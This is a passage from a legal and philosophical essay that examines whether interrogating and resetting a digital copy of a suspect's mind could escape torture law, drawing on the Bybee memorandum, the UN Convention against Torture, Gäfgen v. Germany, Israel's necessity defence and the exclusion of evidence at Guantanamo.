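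With a custodian of this kind, warrants might work. But the same custodian could enforce a complete ban. If it can stop the police from starting a 101st run when the warrant allows 100, it can stop them from starting the first. A ban would be simpler to supervise, because nobody would have to judge the evidence or measure the pain in a hurry. Dershowitz might reply that in a real emergency the government would override the custodian and torture the copy anyway. If so, it could override the limits in a warrant just as easily.

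## The 2002 Bybee memorandum and torture that is erased

A government that wants to torture someone does not have to override the law if its lawyers can read the law narrowly enough. The best-known attempt is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), usually called the Bybee memorandum. It was written with captured members of al-Qaeda in mind, but it relied on a rule that mental suffering is torture only if the harm lasts. Police who can reset a prisoner could use that rule to argue that they had not committed torture, because the reset had erased the harm.

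### Who asked for it and who wrote it

Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel under President George W. Bush, asked the Office of Legal Counsel what US law allowed interrogators to do abroad. The office, part of the Justice Department, tells the rest of the government what the law means, so officials who follow its advice have little reason to fear prosecution. Jay Bybee, who ran it, signed the reply on 1 August 2002. John Yoo, one of his deputies, had drafted most of it, according to the department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility.

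In a second memorandum on the same day, Bybee (2002) told the CIA that the methods it proposed to use on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, would be legal. He again said there that mental harm had to be substantial and sustained, for example lasting months or even years.

In both documents the lawyers interpreted a statute that Congress passed in 1994 to carry out the UN Convention against Torture. Section 2340 of title 18 of the US Code defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". The torturer must act with official authority, and the victim must be "another person within his custody or physical control". The crime carries up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or execution if somebody dies. The statute applies only to torture outside the United States. Other criminal laws cover torture at home.

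The statute does not define severe physical pain. It does define severe mental suffering, as "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes:

- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain or suffering
- using or threatening to use mind-altering drugs or other procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality"
- threatening the victim with imminent death
- threatening that somebody else will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain or such drugs or procedures.

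Mental suffering, however bad, counts only if it has one of the listed causes and leads to prolonged harm.

### Three ways around the statute

Bybee and Yoo began by defining torture as narrowly as they could. They argued that physical pain is severe only if it matches the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They took this test from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain as a possible sign of a medical emergency. These laws were a poor source because they don't specify how much pain an emergency causes, and kidneys can fail almost painlessly.

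The Bybee memorandum also read "specifically intended" narrowly. Severe pain had to be the interrogator's precise objective. In theory, knowing that he would cause it was not enough, though the memorandum acknowledged that a jury would probably infer the intent. For mental suffering, he had to intend the prolonged harm itself, so an honest belief that he would cause no such harm was a complete defence. He could show good faith by reading the professional literature or consulting experts.

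They then argued that the statute could not bind the president in wartime anyway. In their view, Congress has no more power to regulate how the president interrogates enemy fighters than to direct troops on a battlefield, so prosecuting an interrogator for following the president's orders would be unconstitutional. But the US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and about captures in war. Bybee and Yoo also did not discuss the leading case against them, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

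The last part of the memorandum, on defences, uses ticking-bomb reasoning. Bybee and Yoo thought that even if an interrogator broke the statute and the war powers did not protect him, he might plead necessity or self-defence. They wrote that a prisoner "may possess information" that could prevent an attack as deadly as those of September 2001, and that any harm to him would "pale to insignificance" beside that. But their version has no particular bomb or deadline, and nobody knows whether the prisoner has the information. They kept the stakes of the ticking-bomb argument but weakened premises 1 and 2 from facts to possibilities. In *Two Narratives of Torture*, Ip (2009) argues that such ticking-bomb stories, in official documents and on television, helped make torture seem normal between 2001 and 2008.

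### Withdrawal, inquiry and later limits

Someone leaked the memorandum to the press in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it the same month. On 30 December, Daniel Levin, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed its replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). Levin rejected the comparison with organ failure and the claim that mental harm has to last for months or years. He also wrote that a good motive, such as protecting national security, does not stop an act from being torture.

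The replacement changed less than this suggests. Levin left out the war powers and the defences as "unnecessary" because the president had ordered officials not to torture, so he never said Bybee and Yoo were wrong about them. He wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of their conclusions would change. The CIA could therefore keep relying on its existing approvals.

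The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, finished its inquiry in July 2009. It found that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in "reckless disregard" of his duty to give independent and candid advice. But the department overruled both findings and concluded that the two men had shown only "poor judgment", according to JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010). Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo* reported that David Margolis, who made that decision, thought that the memoranda had "significant flaws" and that Yoo's view of presidential power was extreme but sincere. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo was a law professor at Berkeley.

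Limits on interrogation methods came separately. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees and restricted the military to the methods in the army's interrogation manual. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the CIA to follow the same manual and close its prisons. Congress wrote the restriction on the CIA into law in 2015 but exempted the FBI and other federal law enforcement agencies. A police force holding a copy of a suspect's mind would probably fall outside these rules.

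In September 2026, 25 years after the attacks, Orpett (2026) judged in *9/11's Legacy of Torture* that the United States still had not come to terms with the torture or with the law that enabled it. Yoo's career has not suffered much. Tucker (2026) reported in *Professor known for 'torture memos' will advise conspiracy probe* that the Justice Department took him on in June to advise prosecutors investigating whether former officials had conspired against President Trump. Although the memorandum has had no legal force since 2004, the words "prolonged mental harm" are still in the statute.

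### A mock execution followed by a reset

Suppose the police run a copy on a computer outside the United States, and a court accepts that the copy is a person. (Otherwise, the torture statute would not protect it.) An officer holds a gun to the copy's simulated head, the copy believes for an hour that it is about to die, and the technicians then reset it.

The officer has threatened the copy with imminent death, which is one of the four listed causes. Bybee and Yoo gave a mock execution as an example. But an hour of terror is not enough, because even on Levin's reading the threat has to cause some mental damage that continues for a prolonged period. A psychiatrist who examined the copy after the reset would find nothing wrong. The session therefore seems to have caused no prolonged mental harm, so under the statute it did not cause severe mental suffering and was not torture.

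The officer can also make a good case that he did not intend lasting harm. An interrogator who terrifies a human prisoner can only hope that the prisoner will recover, but this officer planned the reset in advance, and the technicians can show that the restored file matches the saved one exactly. Under the Bybee memorandum, his honest belief that no harm would last would protect him even if the reset failed.

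Courts have taken the requirement of prolonged mental harm seriously with human victims. Levin cites a case in which armed men held several people at gunpoint overnight and repeatedly threatened to kill them. A federal judge in Florida dismissed their claim under a similar law, partly because they had not alleged such harm. An appeals court later revived the torture claim, so the case is a weak precedent. But a copy that has been reset cannot point to any lasting effect, which human victims can often do once a lawyer asks.

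Luban and Shue (2011), in *Mental Torture*, criticise US law for recognising mental torture only when the torturer intends long-lasting harm. They trace this definition to a fear that other countries would accuse American law enforcement officers of torture. Its drafters did not intend to exempt sessions that are later erased. They may have assumed that the worst mental torture nearly always has lasting effects, which is false when a copy is reset afterwards.

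### When the reset does not help the police

The loophole is weaker if the copy runs for a long time. Levin notes that mental harm can become prolonged while the abuse continues. His example is a boy whose captors forced him to become a soldier at 14, then drugged him and threatened him with death for three to four years. A copy running at a thousand times normal speed would live through three years in about 26 hours. A court would have to decide whether "prolonged" refers to real time or to time as the copy experiences it. The copy's experience seems the better measure, because the harm is to its mind. If so, the copy suffered prolonged harm before the reset, even though the reset later erased it.

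This gives the police an unpleasant reason to reset more often. One session of 1,000 subjective hours (about six weeks) might cause prolonged harm, while a thousand one-hour sessions, each followed by a reset, might cause none, even though they contain just as much terror.

A prosecutor could also argue that the reset is itself one of the listed causes, a procedure "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". Luban and Newell (2020), in *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, argue that Congress included this clause to ban mind-altering methods that the CIA had studied for fear that its Cold War enemies were using them. Bybee and Yoo thought that drug-induced dementia, which may leave a person unable to retain new information, would qualify. A copy that the police reset every hour is in a similar position, since each reset erases its memories of custody.

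But the comparison with dementia is not close, because dementia damages a person's memory, whereas the reset copy has a healthy memory that somebody keeps setting back. The gap in the copy's memory is permanent, but losing an hour is hard to describe as mental damage. Losing ten subjective years would be much easier to describe that way, particularly if the copy had changed its mind about the bombing in that time.

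If a reset kills the tortured copy, an officer who warns the copy that he is about to reset it is threatening it with imminent death. And if the session was torture on other grounds, the reset, which technicians use to remove the evidence, would expose him to life imprisonment or execution because a death resulted.

### Whether a copy's pain is physical

The requirement of prolonged harm applies only to mental suffering. If the officer burns the copy instead of threatening it, the prosecutor can rely on severe physical pain, which does not have to last. Even Bybee and Yoo, who required physical pain to be intense, required harm beyond the moment only for mental suffering. Judges do consider how long pain lasted when they decide whether it was severe, but an hour of burning would clearly qualify, and the officer would have completed the crime before anyone reset the copy.

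A burn in a simulation may not cause physical pain, however. Levin quotes a dictionary that defines "physical" as relating to the body, as distinct from the mind or spirit. A copy has no body, or only a simulated one. Defence lawyers would say that all its pain is therefore mental, and that judges should not extend a criminal law to cases that Congress never imagined.

The better reply is that physical pain is a feeling that does not require damage to the place where it is felt. An amputee can feel a burning pain in a foot that no longer exists, and nobody would say that he is only worried or sad. If an interrogator caused the same pain by stimulating a prisoner's brain with electrodes, a court would surely call it physical. A copy that feels its hand burning is in much the same position. The fact that the copy runs on a physical computer does not show that its pain is physical, because human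 fear also takes place in a physical brain and still counts as mental under the statute.

The outcome depends almost entirely on how a court classifies the copy's pain. If the court held that all of it is mental, the police could inflict pain of any severity for an hour, reset the copy and stay within the statute. The table applies if the copy is a conscious person and the police meet the statute's other conditions.

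| What the police do | Severe physical pain? | Severe mental suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the copy for an hour, then reset it | Yes, if its pain counts as physical | Probably not |
| Stage a mock execution for an hour, then reset it | No | Probably not |
| Stage mock executions for three subjective years, then reset it | No | Arguably yes, before the reset |
| Stage a mock execution and never reset it | No | Yes, if the harm lasts |
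| Burn the copy while the original watches | Yes for the copy, if its pain counts as physical | Possibly for the original, if the harm to him lasts |

In the last case the police can't erase the original's memory, so he may have nightmares for years. Bybee and Yoo thought that hurting a third party could count as a listed cause, even if the prisoner had no relationship with that person. The original would therefore not have to prove that he and the copy were the same man, or even that he cared about the copy as he would about a relative.

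A prosecutor might not have to prove that the copy felt anything, because Levin concluded that the statute requires only an intention to inflict severe pain. An officer who burns a copy to make it talk usually intends to cause it pain. But an officer who sincerely believed that the copy was only behaving as if it were in pain would lack that intention. The statute would then punish officers who believe that copies are conscious and excuse those who don't, even if their copies suffered equally.

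### Definitions without a duration test

The UN Convention against Torture covers "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental", that an official intentionally inflicts for purposes such as getting information. It does not require mental suffering to last or to have one of four causes. If the copy is a person, an hour of mock execution could be torture under this definition even if someone resets the copy afterwards, and a court would not have to decide whether the copy's pain was physical.

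The United States ratified the treaty with a formal statement that it understood mental suffering in the narrower way, and Congress later copied that statement almost word for word into section 2340. In a letter to Gonzales on the same day as the Bybee memorandum, Yoo, writing for the Office of Legal Counsel (2002), argued that the United States was therefore bound only by the narrower definition. He admitted that a country cannot use such a statement to defeat the purpose of a treaty, but thought this one merely clarified it. That is harder to believe if the statement would permit unlimited terror as long as somebody erased it. Yoo also pointed out that no international court could review what the United States did under the treaty, so the narrower definition would probably decide the matter in practice for an American officer.

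Congress has relaxed the duration test once, for a different crime. As Riggs, Blakeley and Marwaha (2007) point out in *Prolonged Mental Harm*, the Military Commissions Act of 2006 adapted the torture statute's definition for the war crime of cruel or inhuman treatment. For that crime, mental harm no longer has to be prolonged, but it must still be "non-transitory". Harm erased by a reset after an hour would probably fail that test too.

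The Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture, which American states adopted in 1985, is much broader. It also treats as torture methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality or to diminish his physical or mental capacities, even if they cause no pain or anguish. This would clearly cover editing a copy's loyalties to make it cooperate. It might also cover resetting a copy after ten subjective years, which erases the person the copy had become.

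An ordinary reset after an hour is a harder case, because it leaves the copy's personality as it was. The copy's lawyer could argue that the police use resets to stop it from learning who its captors are and how they lie, which diminishes its ability to resist. If a court agreed, even the painless method of deceiving a copy and resetting it after each failure could count as torture. That interpretation seems too broad, since the copy can still think and remember as well as it could before.

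The United States has not joined the Inter-American convention, and joining would not guarantee less torture. Cohan (2007), in *Torture and the Necessity Doctrine*, cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who found that countries in the region that had signed the convention had worse torture records than those that had not. Signing may not have caused this, but the convention's better definition of torture did not prevent the abuse.

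### Defending the torture of a copy that threatens nobody

An officer charged with torturing a copy might plead necessity, one of the defences in the last part of the Bybee memorandum. As Bybee and Yoo describe it, necessity excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, and can even justify killing one person to save two. Because the defence does not depend on the victim's guilt, the officer could use it even if the copy is innocent, though he could equally use it if he had tortured the bomber's child.

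Bybee and Yoo admitted that the defence fails if the defendant knows of a less harmful option. That is a serious problem for anyone who can run a copy, because he can also interview it, deceive it or offer it a deal. The defendant would have to show that these methods had failed or had no realistic chance of working in time. The same condition makes it harder to defend torturing the original, since the police could have questioned his copy first.

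The officer would also have to persuade the court that he prevented more harm than he caused. Under the rules that Bybee and Yoo cite, the court makes that judgment, so his view of the copy as software would not help him. Bybee and Yoo compared one prisoner's pain with hundreds or thousands of deaths. The comparison would be much less favourable to the officer if he put copies through a thousand sessions to gain a small extra chance of saving 100 people.

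It is doubtful that the necessity defence exists for torture at all. Bybee and Yoo noted that courts cannot allow it if Congress has already decided which harm is worse. The UN treaty says that no emergency justifies torture, but Congress did not repeat this in the statute, and they inferred from the omission that courts could allow the defence. But Congress passed the statute to carry out the treaty, so it could just as well have thought the point too obvious to repeat. In 2001 the Supreme Court had also called it an open question whether federal courts may ever recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not written into law. Cohan still thinks the defence should be available when the stakes are high enough.

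Self-defence applies even less well to the copy. Bybee and Yoo conceded that a prisoner "does not himself present a threat of harm", so they relied on an argument by Michael Moore, the legal philosopher who defends a threshold for torturing the innocent. Moore holds that interrogators may hurt a terrorist in defence of others because he has culpably caused the danger. This argument covers the copy only if it is the same person as the bomber, since a new person would not have caused the danger.

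In a footnote, Bybee and Yoo describe how Moore limits his own argument. If a woman learns about an attack from her husband but takes no part in it, self-defence does not justify using force against her, although necessity might. A copy that did not plant the bomb is in nearly the same position. It knows about the plot from the bomber's memories, much as she knows about it from her husband. The copy may well approve of the attack even if she does not, but Moore's distinction depends on whether someone takes part.

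Bybee and Yoo also argued that the nation's right of self-defence could strengthen the interrogator's case. They cited an 1890 decision in which the Supreme Court freed a federal marshal who had shot a man who attacked one of its justices. The decision helps explain why an official may use force on the government's behalf, but the marshal used it against an attacker. The copy has attacked nobody, and it is running only because the government started it.

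## What an absolute ban on torture forbids when the victim is a copy

An American court might consider a plea of necessity or self-defence from an officer accused of torture. International law allows no such defence, because its ban on torture has no exceptions. But the governments that agreed to the ban were thinking of human prisoners, so it may not cover copies.

### Absolute, non-derogable and peremptory

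The ban on torture is absolute, meaning that no competing interest, however great, can outweigh it. It is also non-derogable, meaning that a state may not suspend it, even in war or a public emergency. A right can be non-derogable without being absolute. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may not suspend the right to life in an emergency, but the right protects people only from arbitrary killing, so police may shoot a gunman to save his hostages. The treaty makes no similar exception for torture.

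The ban is also a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by treaty. Two governments could not agree to torture each other's suspects, for example. The International Court of Justice confirmed the ban's peremptory status in *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), a case about Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torturing and killing thousands of people. The court ordered Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. It did not need the peremptory norm to reach that decision, because Senegal had broken its treaty duties anyway, but lawyers now regularly cite what the judges wrote about the norm.

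A ban on torture can be absolute, non-derogable and peremptory without covering every act or every victim. A ban on torturing left-handed people, for example, could have all three properties without protecting anyone right-handed. A government that wanted to torture copies would therefore argue about which acts and victims the ban covers.

### What the treaties forbid

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as severe pain or suffering that an official intentionally inflicts on a person for purposes such as getting information or a confession, punishing or intimidating somebody, or discriminating against them. The definition also covers such pain when an official instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it, but excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions.

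Under Article 2, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and neither can an order from a superior or a public authority. A torture warrant is an order from a public authority, so an interrogator could not rely on one.

| Rule | What it forbids | Can a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture, Articles 1 and 2 | Torture | No |
| Convention against Torture, Article 16 | Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture | The article does not mention emergencies |
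| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 | Both, and medical or scientific experiments without consent | No, under Article 4 |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 3 | Torture, and inhuman or degrading treatment | No, under Article 15 |

The second row shows a possible gap. Article 2 mentions only torture, so a lawyer could argue that an emergency might justify treatment that is merely cruel. The Committee against Torture, the ten experts who monitor the UN convention, rejected this argument in its General Comment 2 of 2008, reasoning that the conditions that lead to ill-treatment often lead to torture. The committee's comments do not bind states. But the other two treaties ban both torture and lesser ill-treatment and allow no suspension of either ban, so a state that has joined one of them gains little from the gap.

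### Why erasing the session is not a defence

Suppose that a copy is a person, and the police burn it for an hour to find the bomb and then reset it. The government can't justify this by pointing to the 100 lives it saved, because Article 2 excludes that argument. Nor does it help to say that an hour is not very long or that the copy no longer remembers it, because the amount of harm matters only if it is being weighed against something else. A court applying the Convention needs to know whether the pain was severe. The Convention doesn't require "prolonged mental harm", so the later reset doesn't change whether the burning was torture.

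The government would have to argue that the session was not torture. It could say that no official took part, but hiring a private company would not help, because the ban also covers acts that officials consent to. An officer could claim that he sincerely believed copies feel nothing. This argument is weaker here than under the US statute, because the committee wants states to judge intent and purpose from the circumstances rather than the torturer's private motives. An officer who burns a copy to make it talk will struggle to make this claim, because his method seems to depend on the copy feeling pain. The most promising argument left is that the copy is not a person.

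Resetting the copy would not meet all the Convention's requirements, although a lawyer might present it as a remedy. Article 14 entitles victims to redress, including the means for "as full rehabilitation as possible", and a reset removes every trace of the torture, which no doctor could do. But the Convention also requires a prompt and impartial investigation, fair compensation, and a chance for the victim to complain. The copy loses that chance when the police reset it.

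### If the copy is a person, and if it is not

No court has had to decide whether a copy is a "person" under these treaties. A government could argue that it is not, because the Convention's preamble refers to "the human family" and "the human person". The copy's lawyer could answer that the treaty exists to stop officials from deliberately causing agony, and that Article 1 allows other laws to define torture more widely. The table shows what follows if a copy is a person and if it is not.

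| What the police do | If the copy is a person | If the copy is not a person |
|---|---|---|
| Question or deceive the copy without hurting it | Not torture, though long isolation might be cruel treatment or worse | The copy has no protection |
| Hurt the copy to make it talk | Torture of the copy | The copy has no protection |
| Hurt the copy while the original watches, to make him talk | Torture of the copy, and possibly of the original | Possibly torture or inhuman treatment of the original |
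| Hurt the original to make the copy talk | Torture of the original | Torture of the original |
| Hurt copies to find out what would break the original | Torture of the copies | No violation until the police try it on the original |
| Leave the copy alone for subjective centuries as a punishment | Almost certainly torture of the copy | The copy has no protection |

In most of these cases, it doesn't matter legally whether the copy and the original are the same person. Article 1 covers pain inflicted on a victim to get information "from him or a third person", so it is torture whether the police hurt the copy to make it talk or to make the original talk. If the original is a different person from the copy, he is the third person. If they are the same person, the police are still seeking information from the victim.

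Article 1 treats punishment the same way. It covers pain inflicted on somebody for an act that "he or a third person has committed", so a court would not have to decide who planted the bomb. A government might make a thousand years of solitude an official sentence for copies and call it a lawful sanction. But most lawyers think a sanction must also be lawful under international standards, since otherwise any state could legalise torture by writing it into its criminal code.

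In the fourth row, the police hope that a copy will give in when it sees the original suffer. If the copy is not a person, it can't be a "third person" under Article 1. But the article lists purposes only as examples ("such purposes as"), and extracting information from a program by hurting a man is close enough to them to be covered.

The fifth row includes the experiment of starting two runs from one saved state and hurting only one copy. If copies are persons, this also breaks the Covenant's ban on experiments without consent. If they aren't, the police could legally test a hundred tortures on copies, and the law would forbid only the last step of using the most effective one on the original.

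The Convention requires states to prevent torture in territory under their jurisdiction, but police in one country could run a copy on rented computers in another. Israel already maintains that the Convention does not apply outside its own territory (*Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention*, 2021). But a state must also be able to prosecute its own nationals for torture wherever they commit it, so using a foreign data centre would not put an officer beyond prosecution.

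### A ten-minute threat in Frankfurt

The Frankfurt kidnapping led to the best-known judgment on a case of this kind. The kidnapper, law student Magnus Gäfgen, had killed eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler on 27 September 2002 and then collected a ransom. Wolfgang Daschner ordered a subordinate to threaten Gäfgen. The threat lasted about ten minutes, and nobody carried it out.

In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a majority of the European Court of Human Rights found that the threat of torture was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to be torture itself, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*. The judges accepted that Daschner was trying to save a child but held that this could not justify the threat. Because the ban is absolute, "there can be no weighing of other interests" against it, according to a passage quoted by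 Strasbourg Observers (2020), a blog about the court.

If the police threaten to torture a copy unless the original talks, the original could rely on this judgment even if copies are not persons. A threat can be ill-treatment without any physical injury, as REDRESS's *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* points out. Gäfgen feared for himself, whereas this suspect may fear for somebody else, but courts also take threats against others seriously. In a 2026 ruling on Khalid Shaikh Mohammad, the alleged planner of the September 2001 attacks, a US military judge listed "explicit threats to murder his child" among the abuses Mohammad had suffered (Lawdragon, 2026).

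A suspect forced to watch the police torture his copy would have to show that he suffered, and whether he did depends on what he thinks the copy is. If he feels only disgust, a court might decide that the police did not hurt him enough to break the ban. He might still argue that making him watch was degrading, since degrading treatment can involve humiliation as well as pain.

Germany also argued that Gäfgen was no longer a victim, because its own courts had condemned the threat and convicted both officers. The European court disagreed, partly because the officers had received only small suspended fines. Resetting a copy is a much weaker response to a violation, since nobody admits it or is punished for it, so a government could hardly claim that the reset meant the copy had never been a victim.

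The judgment is also a problem for Oren Gross's proposal that officials should break the ban openly in an emergency and hope for mercy, because a state violates the ban a second time if its courts are too merciful. An officer in Europe who tortured a copy and confessed could ask for a lighter sentence, but his judges could not treat the crime as trivial.

### Israel's necessity defence

Israel's High Court of Justice tried to combine an absolute ban with some leniency for the interrogator. In September 1999, it ruled that the security service had no legal power to use the methods challenged in the case. According to the UN Committee against Torture, the court also treated the prohibition of "brutal or inhuman means" as absolute. But the judges added that an interrogator on trial for using unlawful physical pressure might plead necessity. They thought the defence might apply even to a bomb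 due to explode in days or weeks, if it was certain to explode and there was no other way to stop it.

That is already a loose version of premise 1, and later cases loosened it further. In *Abu Gosh* (2017) and *Tbeish* (2018), the court refused to order criminal investigations of interrogators whom prisoners had accused of torture. In the second case, the interrogators were looking for hidden weapons, not a bomb about to go off. The state's 2021 report says that interrogators relied on necessity in only a "minute percentage" of terrorism interrogations. This is difficult to check because the service's rules and methods are secret and a court rejected a request to release them. OMCT (2016), an international network of anti-torture groups, counted 1,000 complaints about the service's interrogations since 2001 and no criminal investigations.

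The UN committee has objected to the necessity defence for years. In 2016 it repeated that the ban is "absolute and non-derogable" and complained that Israel had not provided information the committee had requested about how interrogators use the defence. Its latest findings, from November 2025, are harsher. The press release reprinted in Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel* (2025) describes reports of a de facto state policy of widespread torture, which grew much worse after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The committee also criticises Israel for still having no separate crime of torture, keeping the necessity defence, and allowing undisclosed "special means" in interrogations. Israel's representative told the committee that some of its members had relied on disinformation (UN Geneva, 2025).

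Israeli officials defend the rule with the ticking-bomb argument. Expatica reported that the deputy attorney general, Malkiel Blass, gave another UN committee the example of an imminent bomb attack that a country has no other way to prevent. A defender could add that excusing one desperate interrogator is different from permitting torture. The distinction is fair in principle but hard to see in practice if prosecutors accept the excuse whenever an interrogator offers it.

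The 1999 judgment would give little help to an officer who tortured a copy. The judges explained that necessity cannot be the basis of a general power to interrogate because it concerns an individual improvising in response to an unpredictable event. Blackler's officers fit that description, but an officer would have to plan the torture of a copy in advance.

### Two victims with the same right

The legal scholar Steven Greer thinks it is a mistake to call the ban absolute. In articles on *Gäfgen* from 2011 and 2015, Greer argues that Gäfgen and the boy he kidnapped had the same right not to suffer inhuman treatment. For all the police knew, the boy was tied up somewhere and dying of thirst. If they could protect only one of them, the other's right had to give way, so the right cannot be absolute for everybody. Greer sees no good reason to favour the kidnapper. Strasbourg Observers quotes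 Greer's complaint that the court's approach leads to injustice and "legal fetishism".

Bentham's example of a hundred torture victims makes the same problem worse. If the aim is for as few people as possible to suffer torture, the police should torture the one criminal who could free them.

Natasa Mavronicola replied to Greer in 2017 that the state's two duties are of different kinds. It must never torture anyone. It must also protect people from ill-treatment by others, but only by reasonable and lawful means, which exclude torture. On this view the duties never conflict, because a state can always refrain from torture. Article 2 of the Convention supports this view. It requires states to take effective measures to prevent torture, then rules out every justification for committing it.

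Mavronicola's reply explains how the law can be consistent, but Bentham could still ask why the state should have no duty to torture on behalf of a hundred people in a cellar. Anyone who accepts the ban has to think either that torturing a person is much worse than failing to rescue someone from torture, or that officials who are allowed to torture to prevent torture will end up causing more of it. Both positions are reasonable, but calling the ban "absolute" doesn't establish either of them.

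If copies are persons, Bentham's case could involve many more victims. A criminal with a hidden computer might torture 10,000 copies of innocent people at once. If the police had a scan of the criminal, they might find the computer by torturing one copy of him. Greer's question is hardest here, because the victims far outnumber the copy and suffer exactly what it would suffer. But the police would face Bentham's choice only if all the painless methods failed.

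The courts' treatment of evidence in Gäfgen's case also raises a less philosophical doubt about whether the ban is absolute. German courts refused to use the confessions Gäfgen made under the threat, but they used the physical evidence those confessions led to, such as the boy's body. The European court still considered the trial fair, since Gäfgen had confessed again in court. Simonsen, in *Is torture ever justified?*, objects that the judges described the ban as absolute and then let the state benefit from breaking it. This is a good objection to the remedy, but it does not show that the police were allowed to make the threat, because an absolute ban on an act does not settle how a court should treat evidence obtained by breaking the ban.

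### What happened to the September 11 confessions

Article 15 of the Convention separately bars the use of any statement made as a result of torture as evidence in any proceedings, except against the accused torturer to prove that the victim made it. The log of a session with a copy could therefore help to convict the officer who ran the session.

American military judges have recently had to decide how long the effects of coercion last. The CIA waterboarded Khalid Shaikh Mohammad at least 183 times and held him for more than three years. In January 2007, four months after he reached Guantanamo Bay, FBI agents questioned him politely and told him he did not have to take part. Prosecutors called his statements their best evidence against him. On 28 August 2026 the judge, Michael Schrama, excluded the statements. He found that the interviews, which took place in a former CIA prison, "did not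 represent a genuine break from his past treatment". The agents had also never told Mohammad that prosecutors could not use what he had said to the CIA.

Schrama did not decide whether the CIA had tortured Mohammad. In the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Mr. Mohammad's Motion to Suppress Letterhead Memorandum Statements* (2026), he notes that the defence had asked him to rule on whether the statements were voluntary and had reserved its claim about torture. An earlier judge did find that another defendant, Ammar al Baluchi, had been tortured, and excluded his statements in 2025. By October 2026 Schrama had also excluded the FBI statements of the two remaining defendants. Counting a separate case about the bombing of the USS *Cole*, judges had excluded five such confessions and the government had won no rulings, according to Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession*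 (2026). The government's appeal in al Baluchi's case was still pending, and it had decided not to appeal the ruling on Mohammad, to avoid delaying a trial planned for June 2028.

A reset would let prosecutors show a clean break between torture and later statements, which they could not do at Guantanamo. Suppose the police torture a copy on Monday, learn an accomplice's name, and reset the copy. On Tuesday a courteous detective interviews the restarted copy with a real lawyer present. The copy doesn't remember the torture, so its statements could be voluntary in a way that Mohammad's were not.

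But the police have not reset the detective. If he asks about the accomplice because he has read Monday's transcript, torture has still influenced the copy's answer, through his memory instead of the copy's. Schrama noticed something similar when he ruled on Walid bin Attash, whom the FBI had questioned "on topics he had previously been forced to discuss under coercion". To get a statement that torture had not influenced, the police would need a detective who knew nothing about Monday, and if he got the name anyway, Monday's torture was unnecessary.

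### Using a copy's words against the original

If a copy is a person and the police torture it, Article 15 of the UN Convention against Torture excludes its statements from the original's trial too. The rule applies to "any proceedings", whether or not the victim is the defendant. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, similarly excluded statements that foreign officials had obtained by torturing other people.

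If the copy is not a person, or the police only deceived it, the original has to rely on his right not to incriminate himself. *The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror's White Christmas*, a post on an American law school's website, applies this right to Joe, the suspect in the television episode, under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects him from being compelled to be a witness against himself. Joe could argue that the copy is an extension of himself, or at least like his private papers. According to the post, today's Supreme Court would probably reject both arguments, because it could compare the copy to a blood or handwriting sample, which the police may take without consent.

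The comparison with a blood sample suits the stored scan better than the running copy. Like blood, the scan exists whether or not the suspect wants to cooperate. The running copy, however, answers questions, and its confession exists only because it decided to confess or could no longer hold out. If the copy's decision counts as Joe's, the police have compelled Joe to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

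Joe has a further difficulty, because his copy did not know it was talking to the police. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), the Supreme Court let an undercover officer pose as a prisoner and question a suspect without warning him of his rights, because a suspect who thinks he is talking to a cellmate feels no official pressure. Matt plays the same role in the hut. Unlike Perkins, though, Joe's copy had spent what felt like years isolated in the snow with its questioner, which could still make its confession involuntary.

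Prosecutors might prefer to argue that the copy is not Joe. That would make it another witness, and the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. But this right covers only "testimonial" statements, roughly those made with a prosecution in mind, and the copy did not know there would be one. According to the post, the confession might therefore be easier to use if the court treats the copy as an independent witness, though judges would be more likely to call Matt an expert witness and the copy his method of analysis. That may have become harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court limited how far experts can pass on an absent analyst's statements to support their own opinions.

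Prosecutors would benefit from treating the copy as Joe when they explain how it remembers the murder, and as somebody else when Joe claims his right to silence. They could avoid the contradiction by calling the copy a record, like a diary, but they would then have to prove that the record is accurate. American prosecutors must also give the defence any important evidence that favours the defendant. If one run of the copy produced a confession and forty-nine others produced denials or different stories, Joe's lawyer should get all fifty. If the police didn't log the other runs, nobody can tell how selectively they chose the one they brought to court.

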